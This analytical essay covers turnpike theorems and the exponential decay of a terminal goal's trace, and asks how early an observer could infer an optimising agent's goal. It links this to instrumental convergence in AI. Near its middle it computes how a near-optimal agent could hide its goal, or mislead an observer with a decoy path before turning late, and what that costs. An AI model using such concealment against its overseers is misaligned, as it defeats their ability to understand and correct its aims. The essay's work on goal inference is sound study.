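# Traces of Final Goals in Near-Turnpike Trajectories

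## Why different goals produce nearly the same path

A turnpike theorem, in economics and control theory, gives conditions under which the best long-term plan spends most of its time close to a single steady state or path of balanced growth, which economists call the turnpike. The planner's final goal does not change where the turnpike lies, so two planners with quite different goals behave almost alike for years. From the start, however, they usually differ slightly in which resources they build up and how fast. Someone who could measure those differences might learn a planner's goal well before the plans visibly diverge.

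In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks how fast the US economy could grow once AI and robots did all the work. Binder starts from government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and imagines a planner who divides the output of 71 sectors between consumption and new capacity. Whether the planner wants as much electricity or as many shoes as possible at the end, the best plan first builds the mix of sectors that grows fastest as a whole, which is heavy in machinery, metals and construction. It redirects production to electricity or shoes only near the end. Today's economy is far from that mix. In the model, machinery output doubles within months, while electricity output takes about four years to double and another two to double again. By then the economy has nearly reached the fastest-growing mix.

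Binder took the point about electricity and shoes from the turnpike theorem rather than computing it. The model has the planner pursue only one objective, the largest possible final economy in the proportions of the fastest-growing mix. This is a reasonable way to study the transition, but a planner with that objective must finish on the turnpike and so never has to leave it. Binder did not compare a shoe plan with an electricity plan, so the model gives the length of the first stretch but doesn't measure how that stretch varies with the goal.

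### The turnpike idea

The name "turnpike" comes from Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow's 1958 book *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis*. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) reprints the passage, which describes the fastest balanced growth as "exactly like a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads". A turnpike is an American toll motorway. Drivers take the minor roads to the next village, but on a long enough trip they do best to get on the turnpike, even if this adds some distance at either end.

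A long plan has three stages. The agent moves from its starting point to the turnpike, stays near it for a long middle period, and then leaves towards whatever it wants to end with. Trélat and Zuazua describe a crude plan that does nearly as well as the best one. It steers to the turnpike, which is a steady state, in one unit of time, stays there until one unit before the end, and then steers to the final state. The optimal plan makes these transitions more smoothly, and its distance from the turnpike shrinks exponentially with the time since the start and with the time left. If the horizon is short, the path may only arch towards the turnpike without reaching it.

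The turnpike idea goes back to John von Neumann, who showed in 1937 that an economy which feeds all its output back into production has a maximum rate of proportional growth, with a corresponding mix of goods and set of prices. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind Binder's essay, computes this rate for the United States. According to *Samuelson Turnpike and Optimal Growth Theory, 1940s–1960s* (2021), von Neumann's article, which appeared in English in 1945, inspired Samuelson's first turnpike paper. Samuelson conjectured the theorem in a 1949 memorandum for the RAND Corporation. The 1958 proof had a gap, and it covered only a two-sector economy and paths that already lay near the turnpike. Later authors closed the gap and extended the theorem much further. In *Turnpike Theory*, McKenzie (1976) proved versions for economies whose technology changes over time, without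 assuming that any best balanced path exists.

### Why the middle is shared

Different goals produce nearly the same path mainly because growth compounds. With free labour, the 71-sector economy can grow at a continuous rate of about 0.57 a year, which multiplies its size by roughly 300 in ten years. If favouring shoe factories from the start cut the rate to 0.47 (an illustrative figure), the economy would grow by a factor of only about 110. A planner who wants shoes therefore gets far more of them by ignoring shoes for most of the decade and converting the much larger economy to shoe production at the end.

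The same point holds for shadow prices, the value to the planner of one more unit of a stock at a given moment. In the last year the shoe planner and the electricity planner disagree sharply about the value of a shoe factory, but in the first year they disagree much less about the value of a lathe, because both will use it to make machines that make more machines. Only the last few generations of machines will produce shoes or electricity, and each generation between the lathe and the final product reduces the disagreement. The early paths differ because a little disagreement remains even in the first year.

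Roy Radner turned the intuition into a general proof in 1961 by counting losses. Let α be the factor by which the economy grows each period on the turnpike, and value all stocks at the turnpike prices. In any period when the economy's mix lies further than some chosen distance ε from the turnpike mix, the value of its stocks grows by at most δα, where δ is less than one. After T periods, τ of them off the road, the stocks are worth at most δ^τ α^T times their starting value. Now take a lazy alternative. The planner discards whatever keeps the starting stocks from having turnpike proportions, and then grows at α for all T periods. With prices suitably scaled, this achieves K α^T times the starting value, where K is a positive number, no greater than one, that depends on the starting stocks and on the goal. The best plan must do at least as well as the lazy one, so δ^τ cannot be smaller than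 K, and

τ ≤ ln(1/K) / ln(1/δ).

The limit on time away from the turnpike does not depend on the horizon T. If each period away reduces value by 5 percent and K is one quarter, the best plan spends at most 27 periods away, whether it runs for a hundred periods or ten thousand. A goal whose desired mix lies further from the turnpike has a smaller K and therefore a higher limit. If K is one eighth, the limit is 40 periods.

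The goal appears in the bound only through K, so it affects only the limit on how long the path may stay away from the turnpike. The proof doesn't show how two paths differ while both lie within ε of the turnpike, which is where an observer would have to look to infer the goal early.

### What an observer might want to know

"The goal" of an agent can mean several things, and an economic planner who cares about consumption along the way shows how they come apart. HET Website's *Optimal Growth*, a page from a reference site on the history of economic thought, sets out the problem with a finite horizon. The planner chooses consumption c(t) to maximise

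∫₀ᵀ u(c(t)) e^(−(ρ−n)t) dt

subject to

dk/dt = f(k) − c − nk, k(0) = k₀, k(T) ≥ k_T.

Here k is capital per worker, f(k) is output per worker, n is population growth, u measures the satisfaction from consumption, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The terminal goal is k_T, the capital the planner must have at the horizon T. The running preferences are u and ρ, which cover the planner's dislike of uneven consumption and its patience.

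Unlike k_T, ρ affects where the turnpike is, because the steady state lies where one more unit of capital yields exactly ρ. Two planners who differ in patience therefore settle at different levels of capital, however long the horizon. Binder's economy shows how visible running preferences can be. It doubles roughly every year if it reinvests everything and every 20 months if it reinvests half. An observer would notice that difference within a few years and learn how much the planner cares about present consumption, but not whether the planner ultimately wants shoes or electricity.

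The horizon is hard to separate from the terminal goal. HET Website draws several paths from the same starting capital. A planner who consumes very little at first reaches the target k_T early, and if the same path continues, capital overshoots the target. That continued path is optimal for a planner with a later deadline and a correspondingly larger target. The two planners act identically until the first deadline passes. The problem remains with more kinds of capital, because any stretch of an optimal path is itself the best way to get from its first point to its last in the time it takes. An observer who does not know the horizon can at best narrow the goal to a family of possibilities, such as one mix of capital by 2040 or another by 2050.

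The residual trace is the part of a path near the turnpike that depends on the agent's goal. For two possible terminal goals A and B, with everything else equal, it is the difference Δ(t) = x_A(t) − x_B(t) between the stocks that agents with these goals would hold at time t. In some problems, Δ is exactly zero until a fixed time before the end. Whenever Δ is not zero, an observer with perfect measurements and a perfect model of the economy could tell A from B. Real observers have neither, so whether they can tell A from B depends on what they can observe, how noisy their observations are and which goals A and B are.

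The first of these is easy to underrate, because total electricity output might look the same under both goals even when orders for particular machines differ. To see the effect of noise, suppose the observer measures one stock repeatedly, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. Each measurement then adds Δ²/(2σ²) on average to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true goal. If Δ is as large as σ, ten measurements typically give odds better than 100 to 1. If Δ is a tenth of σ, reaching 100 to 1 typically takes about 920. Repeated measurement helps only against random error. If the observer is wrong about the technology, the starting stocks or the agent's running preferences by more than Δ, further measurements may only increase the observer's confidence in the wrong goal.

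The list of candidate goals matters as much. Choosing between shoes and electricity is much easier than identifying one goal among all possible goals, many of which call for nearly the same final mix and so have almost no Δ between them.

### Instrumental convergence

Turnpike theorems are a precise case of a looser idea from the philosophy of AI. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as survival, resources and the preservation of their own aims. It matters to its best-known advocates, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, because it would allow predictions about a machine whose final goal nobody knows. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point with aliens, whose strategy an onlooker can recognise as the product of planning without knowing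 its purpose, because many purposes lead to that strategy. Seeing the strategy therefore does little to identify the purpose.

Researchers disagree about how strong the convergence is. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a qualified version of the convergence claim. Tarsney considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utilities are drawn at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance and excludes no pattern of preferences except complete indifference. Tarsney defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one option keeps everything that another offers and adds something, the agent is more likely than not to take it. If the option extends the range in every direction, as more money or energy might, the agent takes it with probability one.

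Most real choices involve giving something up, though, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what a random agent will prefer. With three possible outcomes, for example, one option might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving even odds on the other two. Another might let it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome picks the first option, while an agent that only wants one outcome picks the second, which gives it a 3/5 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/2. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts most for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and may predict rather little for agents in a crowded world where gaining power requires sacrifices.

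Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds still less. Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but over complete descriptions of the world, which include the agent's own choice. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With three or more acts, it is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Even with the biases, every act in a one-off decision among n acts has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being chosen, or a quarter when there are three. Gallow adds that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. For example, a billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, but few people try to become billionaires.

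Tarsney's and Gallow's accounts differ mainly in what an agent can want. Tarsney's agents care about final outcomes, while Gallow's may also care about how they reach them. A planner in the original turnpike theorem cares only about the stocks it holds on a distant date. The theorem yields such strong convergence because of this restriction and the long horizon. The theorem also ranks options that Tarsney's notion of power leaves unranked. Extra lathes and extra power stations each open possibilities that the other does not, but over enough rounds of reinvestment nearly every planner comes to value them in the same ratio.

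An observer can learn more about an agent's goals when convergence is weak. If every goal leads to the same act, seeing that act leaves the odds between goals unchanged. In Tarsney's three-outcome example, the choice separates agents that fear one outcome from agents that want one. In Gallow's two-act case, the choice gives a full bit of information about the agent's desires, the most that any choice between two acts can give. However, some of that information may be about a liking for the act itself. An agent that builds power stations early might want electricity at the end, or might like building power stations.

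## How fast the trace of a terminal goal fades

Radner's argument leaves open how much two paths differ once both are close to the turnpike. The difference depends mainly on the time to go, meaning the time left before the horizon ends. In well-behaved problems, it shrinks exponentially as the time to go increases. The decay rate largely determines how early an observer could infer the goal from the path.

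A problem with a single stock shows the pattern. The stock x starts at zero, which is also the turnpike. The agent chooses the speed u at which x changes and must bring x to a target g at time T. It wants to minimise

∫₀ᵀ (x² + u²) dt, with dx/dt = u, x(0) = 0 and x(T) = g.

The x² term makes it costly to be away from zero, and the u² term makes it costly to hurry. Without the target the agent would stay at zero for ever. With it, the best path is

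x(t) = g sinh(t) / sinh(T),

where sinh(t) is (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/2. Except near the start, this is almost exactly g e^(−(T−t)). In other words, x equals its final value divided by e, about 2.72, once for every unit of time to go.

Two agents have a horizon of 20 and opposite targets, g = +1 and g = −1. Their stocks differ by 0.74 one unit before the end, by about 0.013 with 5 units to go, and by about 0.00009 with 10 to go. Both stocks start at zero, but even then the goal leaves an extremely faint trace, since the agents move in opposite directions with velocities that differ by about 8×10⁻⁹.

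### The exponential inequality

Trélat and Zuazua prove the same pattern for any number of stocks, provided that the stocks respond linearly and the costs are quadratic. Let x(t) be the list of stocks at time t and u(t) the list of controls, the quantities that the agent can set directly. The stocks follow dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where the matrix A describes how they change by themselves and B how they respond to the controls. The agent must go from x₀ to x₁ in time T while minimising

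∫₀ᵀ [(x − x_d)ᵀ Q (x − x_d) + (u − u_d)ᵀ R (u − u_d)] dt.

Here x_d and u_d are the levels the agent would like to keep along the way, and the matrices Q and R set the penalty for departing from them. Both matrices are positive definite, so every departure is penalized. The system must also be controllable, meaning the agent can steer it from any state to any other.

The turnpike is the steady state x̄, with control ū, that has the lowest cost per unit of time among all states at which the stocks stand still. It comes with a shadow price λ̄ for each stock. If λ(t) is the shadow price along the optimal path, then for every sufficiently long horizon

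‖x(t) − x̄‖ + ‖u(t) − ū‖ + ‖λ(t) − λ̄‖ ≤ C (‖x₀ − x̄‖ + ‖x₁ − x̄‖) (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))).

The double bars denote the length of a vector. C is a positive constant and ν is the decay rate. Both depend only on A, B, Q and R, not on the horizon, the starting point or the target. The term e^(−νt) covers the opening transient, while the agent is approaching the turnpike, and e^(−ν(T−t)) covers the departure at the end. In the one-stock problem, x̄, ū and λ̄ are all zero and ν is 1.

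The inequality comes from Pontryagin's maximum principle, which links the n stocks to their n shadow prices through 2n differential equations that any optimal path must satisfy. Near the turnpike, the solutions combine 2n basic patterns, or modes. Controllability and positive costs ensure that each mode grows or shrinks exponentially. A symmetry of the equations pairs every growing mode with one that shrinks at the same rate, so n modes grow and n shrink. In the one-stock problem, the equations are dx/dt = λ and dλ/dt = x, so x + λ grows like eᵗ and x − λ shrinks like e⁻ᵗ.

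The n starting stocks and n final stocks together give the 2n conditions needed to fix a path. The starting stocks mostly fix the shrinking modes, which die away as the agent settles on the turnpike. The final stocks mostly fix the growing modes, and the trace of a terminal goal consists of these modes while they are still small, long before time T. If a mode grows at rate ν and reaches a moderate size at T, its size at an earlier time t is e^(−ν(T−t)) times its size at T.

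The same equations imply that the trace never vanishes completely. If two agents with different targets had the same stocks and the same shadow prices at any moment, they would follow the same path from then on and finish in the same place. For the same reason, as Trélat and Zuazua point out, a path never reaches the turnpike exactly unless it both starts and ends there. In principle, then, any stretch of the path identifies the target, however short or early. Problems with kinks or hard limits, however, can have an exact turnpike.

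For nonlinear problems, the survey gives a local version. It applies to the best path among those that stay near a given steady state, and it requires that the costs curve upwards there and that the agent can steer the system nearby. The decay can also be slower than exponential. For some systems with infinitely many state variables, including models of rotating flexible beams, mathematicians have so far proved only that paths approach the turnpike at a polynomial rate. If a nonlinear problem has several equally good turnpikes, the target can determine which one the agent uses, and that trace does not fade.

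### Changing only the goal

The inequality bounds the distance from a path to the turnpike, but an observer needs the distance between two paths. Near the start the bound is large for every target, because every agent has yet to travel from x₀ to the turnpike. Two agents with the same start and the same running preferences make nearly the same journey. In the linear-quadratic problem, subtracting one path from the other removes everything they share. What remains is itself the optimal path of a simpler problem, which starts at zero and ends at the difference between the two targets, g_A − g_B. At time zero its shrinking modes must exactly cancel its growing ones, which are then only about e^(−νT) in size. The residual trace Δ(t) therefore satisfies

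‖Δ(t)‖ ≤ C′ ‖g_A − g_B‖ e^(−ν(T−t)),

with another constant C′ and no term for the start. This is bad news for anyone who hopes to read the terminal goal from the opening transient. The agent may be very busy then, moving large stocks quickly, but almost all of that activity reflects where it started and where the turnpike lies.

Mathematicians call results of this kind exponential decay of sensitivity. Breiten and Pfeiffer (2018), in *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method for Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control*, proved one for agents that have a cost on the final state instead of a fixed target. Their theorem also covers systems with infinitely many state variables. It requires only that the agent can stabilise the system, a weaker condition than full controllability, and that anything that would otherwise persist or grow affects the running cost. Under these conditions,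 the effect of changing the linear part of the terminal cost shrinks exponentially as the time remaining increases, at a rate that does not depend on the horizon.

The argument needs more care in nonlinear problems, because the difference between two optimal paths is no longer an optimal path. In *Exponential Decay in the Sensitivity Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamic Programming*, Na and Anitescu (2019) divided time into stages and proved that the effect of a small change in the data at stage i on the best action at stage k shrinks exponentially with the number of stages between them. Their data are the starting state and reference values along the way, not the terminal cost, so the theorem does not directly cover changes to the terminal goal.

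Their main assumption is a lower bound on curvature. When the agent departs from its optimal path in any feasible direction, the cost must rise, to second order, by at least γ times the squared size of the departure, where the constant γ is the same for every horizon. Without a common γ, longer horizons could bring ever flatter directions, in which the agent can move with almost no increase in cost, and a change far in the future could then affect the present. The costs need not be convex at each stage. In one example, the agent benefits from changing x quickly, but the assumption still holds because the cost of being away from zero outweighs this benefit. Na and Anitescu say they find it hard to characterise how often the condition holds in practice.

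Shin and Zavala (2021), in *Controllability and Observability Imply Exponential Decay of Sensitivity in Dynamic Optimization*, included the terminal cost. If only the terminal data change, from d_N to d_N′, their bound becomes

‖w_i − w_i′‖ ≤ Υ ρ^(N−i) ‖d_N − d_N′‖,

where w_i collects the stocks, controls and shadow prices at stage i, N is the last stage, and the constants Υ > 0 and ρ < 1 do not depend on N. They also replaced the abstract conditions with two that are easier to interpret. Uniform controllability means that within some fixed number of stages the agent can move the system in every direction without extreme effort. Uniform observability means that any disturbance of the stocks affects the running cost within some fixed number of stages. In the one-stock problem the x² term provides observability. Without it nothing would hold the agent at zero in the meantime, and the target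 would show in its pace from the start.

Grüne, Schaller and Schiela (2020), in *Abstract Nonlinear Sensitivity and Turnpike Analysis*, used the same idea to derive the turnpike property itself. An agent that stayed at the steady state for the whole horizon would satisfy the equations for an optimal path except at the two ends, where it would have the wrong starting stocks and the wrong final shadow prices. They treat these mismatches as disturbances and show that their effects decay towards the middle. Errors in calculating the distant part of a plan also decay, so they hardly alter the present action, for the same reason that a different terminal goal hardly alters it. An engineer who will use only the first part of a plan before planning again can therefore compute the distant part coarsely.

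The theorem closest to the present question is in Huang and Song (2026), *Horizon-Uniform Sensitivity and Decay of Terminal Reward Perturbations in Discrete-Time Pontryagin Systems*. Two agents start from the same state near the turnpike. They have the same dynamics and running costs but different terminal rewards, r_A and r_B. At time t, the difference between their stocks, shadow prices and controls is at most

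C e^(−α(T−t)) × (the largest difference between the slopes of r_A and r_B).

Slopes matter because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change what the agent should do. The rate α can be any number below γ, here the rate of the slowest growing or shrinking mode. The theorem assumes that every mode grows or shrinks, that the two rewards have nearly the same curvature, and that the condition at the end determines the growing modes. The last assumption can fail if the reward rises too steeply. In the one-stock problem, bringing x to a distant value incurs a penalty of about x², so with a reward of 2x² at the end, the agent would gain more the further it went, and no best plan would exist.

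Huang and Song tested the rate on a system with two stocks and slightly nonlinear dynamics. They added a small linear term to the terminal reward and measured the change in the agent's first action for horizons of 20, 25, 30 and 35 periods. The effect shrank at an exponential rate of about 0.587 per period, as the theory predicts, so each extra period removed about 44 percent of what remained.

The effects of some goal changes fade twice as fast. In a linear version of the system, Huang and Song changed only the curvature of the terminal reward, which sets how strongly ending away from the turnpike is penalized. The effect on the agent's first response to a given starting position faded at a rate of 1.172. Such a change matters only if the agent would otherwise end away from the turnpike. The agent's initial displacement shrinks over the horizon, and the effect of the new curvature then shrinks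 again between the end of the horizon and the beginning. In the one-stock problem, if the agent starts at x = 1 with 20 units to go, requiring it to finish at exactly zero instead of letting it finish anywhere changes its opening speed by only 1.7×10⁻¹⁷.

The nonlinear theorems are local. They apply only to goals that are close to each other and paths that stay near a reference path or steady state, so they may not cover goals as different as a shoe planner's and an electricity planner's. In the linear-quadratic case, the bound holds for targets any distance apart. Huang and Song prove their result for paths that satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum, and such paths are not always optimal.

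### When an observer could tell

Suppose an observer knows everything about the one-stock agent except whether its target is +1 or −1. The observer's readings of x contain white noise, a random error that is independent from one instant to the next. The noise has intensity σ, meaning the average reading over one unit of time differs from the true average of x by a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

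The evidence is again the average gain in the logarithm of the odds for the true target, a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true target is +1, each set of readings changes that logarithm by ln(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of those readings under the targets +1 and −1. The divergence averages this over all the readings that the agent might produce. Its unit is the nat, and D nats typically multiply the odds in favour of the true target by e^D. With white noise, the evidence that has accumulated when τ units remain is

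D(τ) = (1/2σ²) ∫₀^(T−τ) Δ(t)² dt ≈ e^(−2τ)/σ².

Three nats of evidence give typical odds of about 20 to 1. The observer reaches three nats about 4.1 units before the end if σ is 0.01, and 6.4 units before if σ is 0.001. The horizon does not appear in the formula, so these figures are the same for a plan of 20 units and a plan of 2,000. Whenever the observer stops, 86 percent of the evidence has come from the last unit of time. To collect three nats in the first unit of a 20-unit plan, the observer would need a σ of about 2×10⁻⁹.

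Making the instruments ten times as precise brings the moment of detection forward by only ln 10, or 2.3 units. Watching n independent runs by agents with the same target brings it forward by ½ ln n, so a hundred runs help as much as a tenfold gain in precision. An observer who wants more certainty has to wait longer. At three nats, the readings still favour the wrong target about 11 percent of the time. Reducing this to 1 percent takes nearly 11 nats, which the observer reaches 3.4 units before the end if σ is 0.01.

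The evidence is also proportional to the square of the distance between the two targets. If the candidates are 1 and 0.8 instead of 1 and −1, the observer has to wait 2.3 time units longer and gets three nats only 1.8 units before the end. If the horizon is also unknown, a target of 1 at time 20 looks the same as a target of 2.72 at time 21, so the readings can reveal the target's sign but not its size.

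The decay rate matters more than any of this. If the penalty for being away from zero is only x²/100 per unit of time, the rate falls from 1 to 0.1, because the agent has less reason to delay leaving zero. On a long enough horizon, the observer with σ = 0.01 then collects three nats about 52 time units before the end instead of 4.1. How early a terminal goal shows therefore depends heavily on the agent's running preferences, which have nothing to do with the goal.

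### Agents that are only nearly optimal

All these figures assume that the agent follows the best path exactly, but it gains almost nothing by doing so. The best path to a target of 1 has a cost of coth(T), where coth is the ratio of cosh to sinh, and this is practically 1 for a long horizon. If the agent instead stayed at exactly zero until τ units remained and then took the best path from there, the cost would be coth(τ), which is higher by about 2e^(−2τ). The table compares this extra cost with the size of the trace and with the evidence available to an observer with σ = 0.01.

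| Time to go (τ) | Difference between the two stocks | Evidence so far (nats) | Extra cost of staying at zero until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1,350 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 183 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.037 | 3.4 | 0.07% |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.45 | 0.009% |
| 10 | 0.00009 | 0.00002 | 0.0000004% |

The observer reaches three nats of evidence 4.1 units before the end. By then, an agent that has shown no trace of its goal has incurred an extra cost of 0.06 percent, so an agent that accepts any plan within 0.1 percent of the best could show no trace until then. A more precise instrument makes the problem worse, because the extra cost is always 2σ² times the evidence, and a smaller σ means a smaller extra cost for the same evidence. With σ = 0.001, the observer could reach three nats 6.4 units before the end, but only if the agent cares about savings of 0.0006 percent.

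The theory of turnpikes does not exclude such agents. Grüne (2021), in *Dissipativity and optimal control*, reviews a condition called strict dissipativity, under which time spent away from the turnpike always carries a cost. Write ℓ(x, u) for the cost of one period, x⁺ for the next state and x^e, u^e for the state and control on the turnpike. The condition requires a function S, bounded from below, such that

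ℓ(x, u) − ℓ(x^e, u^e) + S(x) − S(x⁺) ≥ a(‖x − x^e‖),

where a is zero at zero and increases with distance. S keeps account of what the agent can gain temporarily by running stocks down. Adding up this inequality over the whole horizon limits the total time away from the turnpike, much as Radner's proof does. The limit applies to every path whose cost is within a fixed amount δ of the best, not just to the best path. In discrete time, if the agent can steer the system to the turnpike and control it nearby, strict dissipativity is in fact equivalent to this near-optimal turnpike property.

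Near-optimal agents must therefore share the turnpike, but they need not share the small deviations that reveal the target. In the one-stock problem, a tolerance of a tenth of a percent lets x stray from the best path by up to 0.022 at any moment, which is more than the difference between the two paths when 5 units remain. An agent could even mislead the observer deliberately by following the path to −1 until 4.1 units remain and then turning towards +1. This is about 0.24 percent worse than going directly to +1, a loss four times as large as that from staying at zero.

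A standard engineering method produces agents of this kind without any intention to hide. In receding-horizon control, the agent plans over a short window, carries out the first part of the plan, and then plans again from its new state. It must also value the stocks left at the end of each window. Breiten and Pfeiffer use the turnpike's shadow prices for this, and use the true terminal cost only in the last plan, which runs to the end of the horizon. Until then, two such agents with different terminal goals act identically. The error from ignoring the goal shrinks exponentially as the last plan gets longer, so the agents lose very little.

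However, an agent with a tolerance can omit the trace but does not have to. Whether the trace appears depends on how the agent finds its plan, not on how much the trace is worth to it. If the observer knows the agent's planning method and the method is deterministic, the observer can run it once for each candidate goal and compare the results with the agent's behaviour. This comparison cancels out errors that are the same for every goal.

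An agent could solve the one-stock problem with the simplest method in *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* (Caillau, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022), which divides time into steps, holds the speed constant during each one, and minimises the resulting sum. With steps as coarse as half a unit, the agent's answer is visibly wrong, but the trace remains. The decay rate is 0.99 instead of 1, and with 10 units of time left, the difference between the two paths is about 11 percent larger than it should be. An observer who knows the step length can correct for this.

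The observer needs to know the method in detail because, as Caillau and colleagues warn, methods of this type may find only a plan that is better than its close neighbours. Trélat and Zuazua give an example in which the best plan circles the origin at a distance of about 3, while a locally best plan stays near a point half a unit from the origin and is 15 percent worse on the objective. An observer who expected the wrong plan would make an error far larger than any trace of the target. The agent's own rounding can also hide the trace. Over a horizon of 20, a solver that leaves unpredictable errors of a millionth in the opening speed hides a difference of 8×10⁻⁹, even from an observer who has a copy of the program.

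## Traces that last: pace, patience and irreplaceable stocks

An agent that starts far from the turnpike makes large movements at first. An observer can easily measure these, but they mostly reveal running preferences, such as patience. The main exception is the use of irreplaceable stocks, which a terminal goal can change substantially from the first day.

### What the opening pace reveals

Economists usually study the pace of accumulation with the Ramsey growth model, the problem of consumption and capital introduced earlier. Suppose population is constant, capital wears out at a rate δ, and satisfaction is u(c) = c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), or ln c if θ is 1. The number θ measures the planner's dislike of uneven consumption. HET Website shows that as the planner's horizon lengthens, the planner's path gets closer to the one followed when there is no final date. The path with no final date therefore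 approximates the pace of a long plan's opening transient.

Two equations describe it:

dk/dt = f(k) − δk − c

(1/c) dc/dt = (f′(k) − δ − ρ)/θ.

The first equation is an accounting identity. In the second, consumption grows as long as the return on capital, net of depreciation, exceeds the discount rate ρ, and it grows more slowly if θ is high. Consumption is constant at the steady state k\*, so f′(k\*) = ρ + δ. The turnpike therefore depends on patience and technology but not on θ.

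To find the speed of approach, let κ be the distance of capital from k\* and γ the distance of consumption from its own steady level c\*. Close to the turnpike,

dκ/dt = ρκ − γ and dγ/dt = −(m/θ)κ,

where m = −c\*f″(k\*) is positive because returns to capital diminish. Solutions of the form e^(μt) must satisfy μ² − ρμ − m/θ = 0. The negative root is −s, with

s = ½(√(ρ² + 4m/θ) − ρ),

and s is the rate at which the gap closes.

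With output k^(1/3), depreciation of 5 percent and ρ = 3 percent, m is 0.0101. If θ is 1, s is 0.087 and half the gap closes in about 8 years. If θ is 4, s is 0.038 and it takes about 18 years. A planner with a higher θ dislikes uneven consumption more, so it is less willing to give up consumption now for more later.

Suppose capital starts 10 percent below the turnpike. A planner with θ = 1 initially saves 23 percent of output, and one with θ = 4 saves 21 percent. Now give the first planner a 50-year horizon and change only its terminal capital goal, from 10 percent below the turnpike to 10 percent above it. Its initial saving rises by 0.05 percent of output. An observer who misjudged θ by about 0.02 would mispredict initial saving by the same amount. With a 100-year horizon, the effect of the terminal goal falls to 0.00015 percent of output.

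The observer can still use the pace to judge when the goal will show. A terminal goal's trace decays at the rate s + ρ, the positive root of the equation. Without discounting, this rate would equal s, as in the problems discussed earlier. The trace halves with every additional 5.9 years to go for the planner with θ = 1, and with every additional 10.3 years for the planner with θ = 4. A planner that approaches the turnpike slowly also starts leaving it early. With a 50-year horizon, the same change of goal alters the second planner's initial saving by 0.3 percent of output, six times as much as the first planner's.

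An observer needs to know the technology to infer θ from the pace. If output were k^0.6, which is more plausible when capital includes skills and education, half the gap would take about 18 years to close even with θ = 1. An observer who assumed an exponent of one third would then estimate θ at about 4. The saving rate could correct this mistake, since on the turnpike this economy saves 37.5 percent of its output and the original one saves 21 percent.

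### Preferences that move the turnpike

The planner's patience leaves a trace that doesn't fade. If the discount rate ρ is 4 percent instead of 3, the planner settles at 16 percent less capital and stays there for the whole middle of the plan, so each year's measurement adds evidence. Even if the random error in each measurement is as large as the gap between the two turnpikes, six yearly measurements typically give an observer odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the true rate.

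Any other change in what the agent values along the way can have the same effect, because the running payoff determines which steady state is best. This matters for goal inference because many final goals concern what happens along the way. Someone who wants people to have shoes probably wants them to have shoes every year. Suppose we treat Binder's economy as a single stock that grows at 0.57 a year when fully reinvested, and its planner values the logarithm of each year's shoe consumption, with a discount rate of 3 percent and no final date. This planner turns 3 percent of its capital into shoes each year and lets the economy grow at 0.54. An observer could infer its preference from the yearly shoe production but hardly from the growth rate, which is close to the maximum.

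If the planner instead valued shoes in proportion to their number, it would have no reason to spread them over time. It would reinvest almost to the end of a finite plan, because each pair given up now allows many more pairs later. It would then behave much like a planner that wanted shoes only at the end. How early a goal of having shoes every year shows therefore depends on how quickly the value of additional shoes diminishes within each year.

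### A stock that the agent cannot rebuild

A planner has a fixed stock S₀ of some resource, say oil, and extracts x(t) per year. It maximises

∫₀ᵀ ln(x) e^(−ρt) dt, with dS/dt = −x, S(0) = S₀ and S(T) = S_T.

The terminal goal is S_T, the amount that must remain in the ground. University of Oslo's *Lecture Note 1* (2016) derives the main condition for a planner with no final date. The value of one more unit extracted, discounted to the present, must be the same at every date. Otherwise the planner could gain by moving a unit from one date to another. Here this value is e^(−ρt)/x(t). Call it λ, the shadow price of the stock in present value. Then x(t) = e^(−ρt)/λ, and since total extraction must equal S₀ − S_T,

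x(t) = ρ(S₀ − S_T) e^(−ρt) / (1 − e^(−ρT)).

A planner who must leave half the stock always extracts exactly half as much as one who may use it all. With a stock of 100, a discount rate of 3 percent and a long horizon, the first planner extracts 1.5 units in the first year and the second about 3. Lengthening the horizon from 500 years to 5,000 makes no measurable difference.

Unlike machines, oil in the ground doesn't multiply, so waiting to build the reserve doesn't reduce the amount of extraction the planner must give up. The planner gives up a little at every date because concentrating the loss in a few years would lower total satisfaction more. The shadow price λ changes over time only if the size of the stock affects current satisfaction or the growth of some stock. Here it affects neither, so λ stays constant and the terminal condition affects extraction from the start. Other forms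 of u may not give exactly half, but a larger reserve always means a higher λ and less extraction at every date.

An observer can detect a reserve without precise measurements. If yearly extraction figures have a random error of 10 percent, a single figure gives 24 nats of evidence to distinguish a reserve of half the stock from no reserve. For a reserve of one tenth, six yearly figures are enough to reach three nats, or odds of about 20 to 1.

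A planner with such a goal loses a lot by hiding it. Suppose the planner that must leave half the stock extracts at the other planner's rate for the first ten years, then does its best with what remains above the reserve. Its loss is equivalent to cutting consumption by 13 percent at every date. If it hides the reserve for only one year, the equivalent cut is about 1 percent. In the earlier one-stock problem, hiding the target until late was equivalent to a cut of only 0.06 percent.

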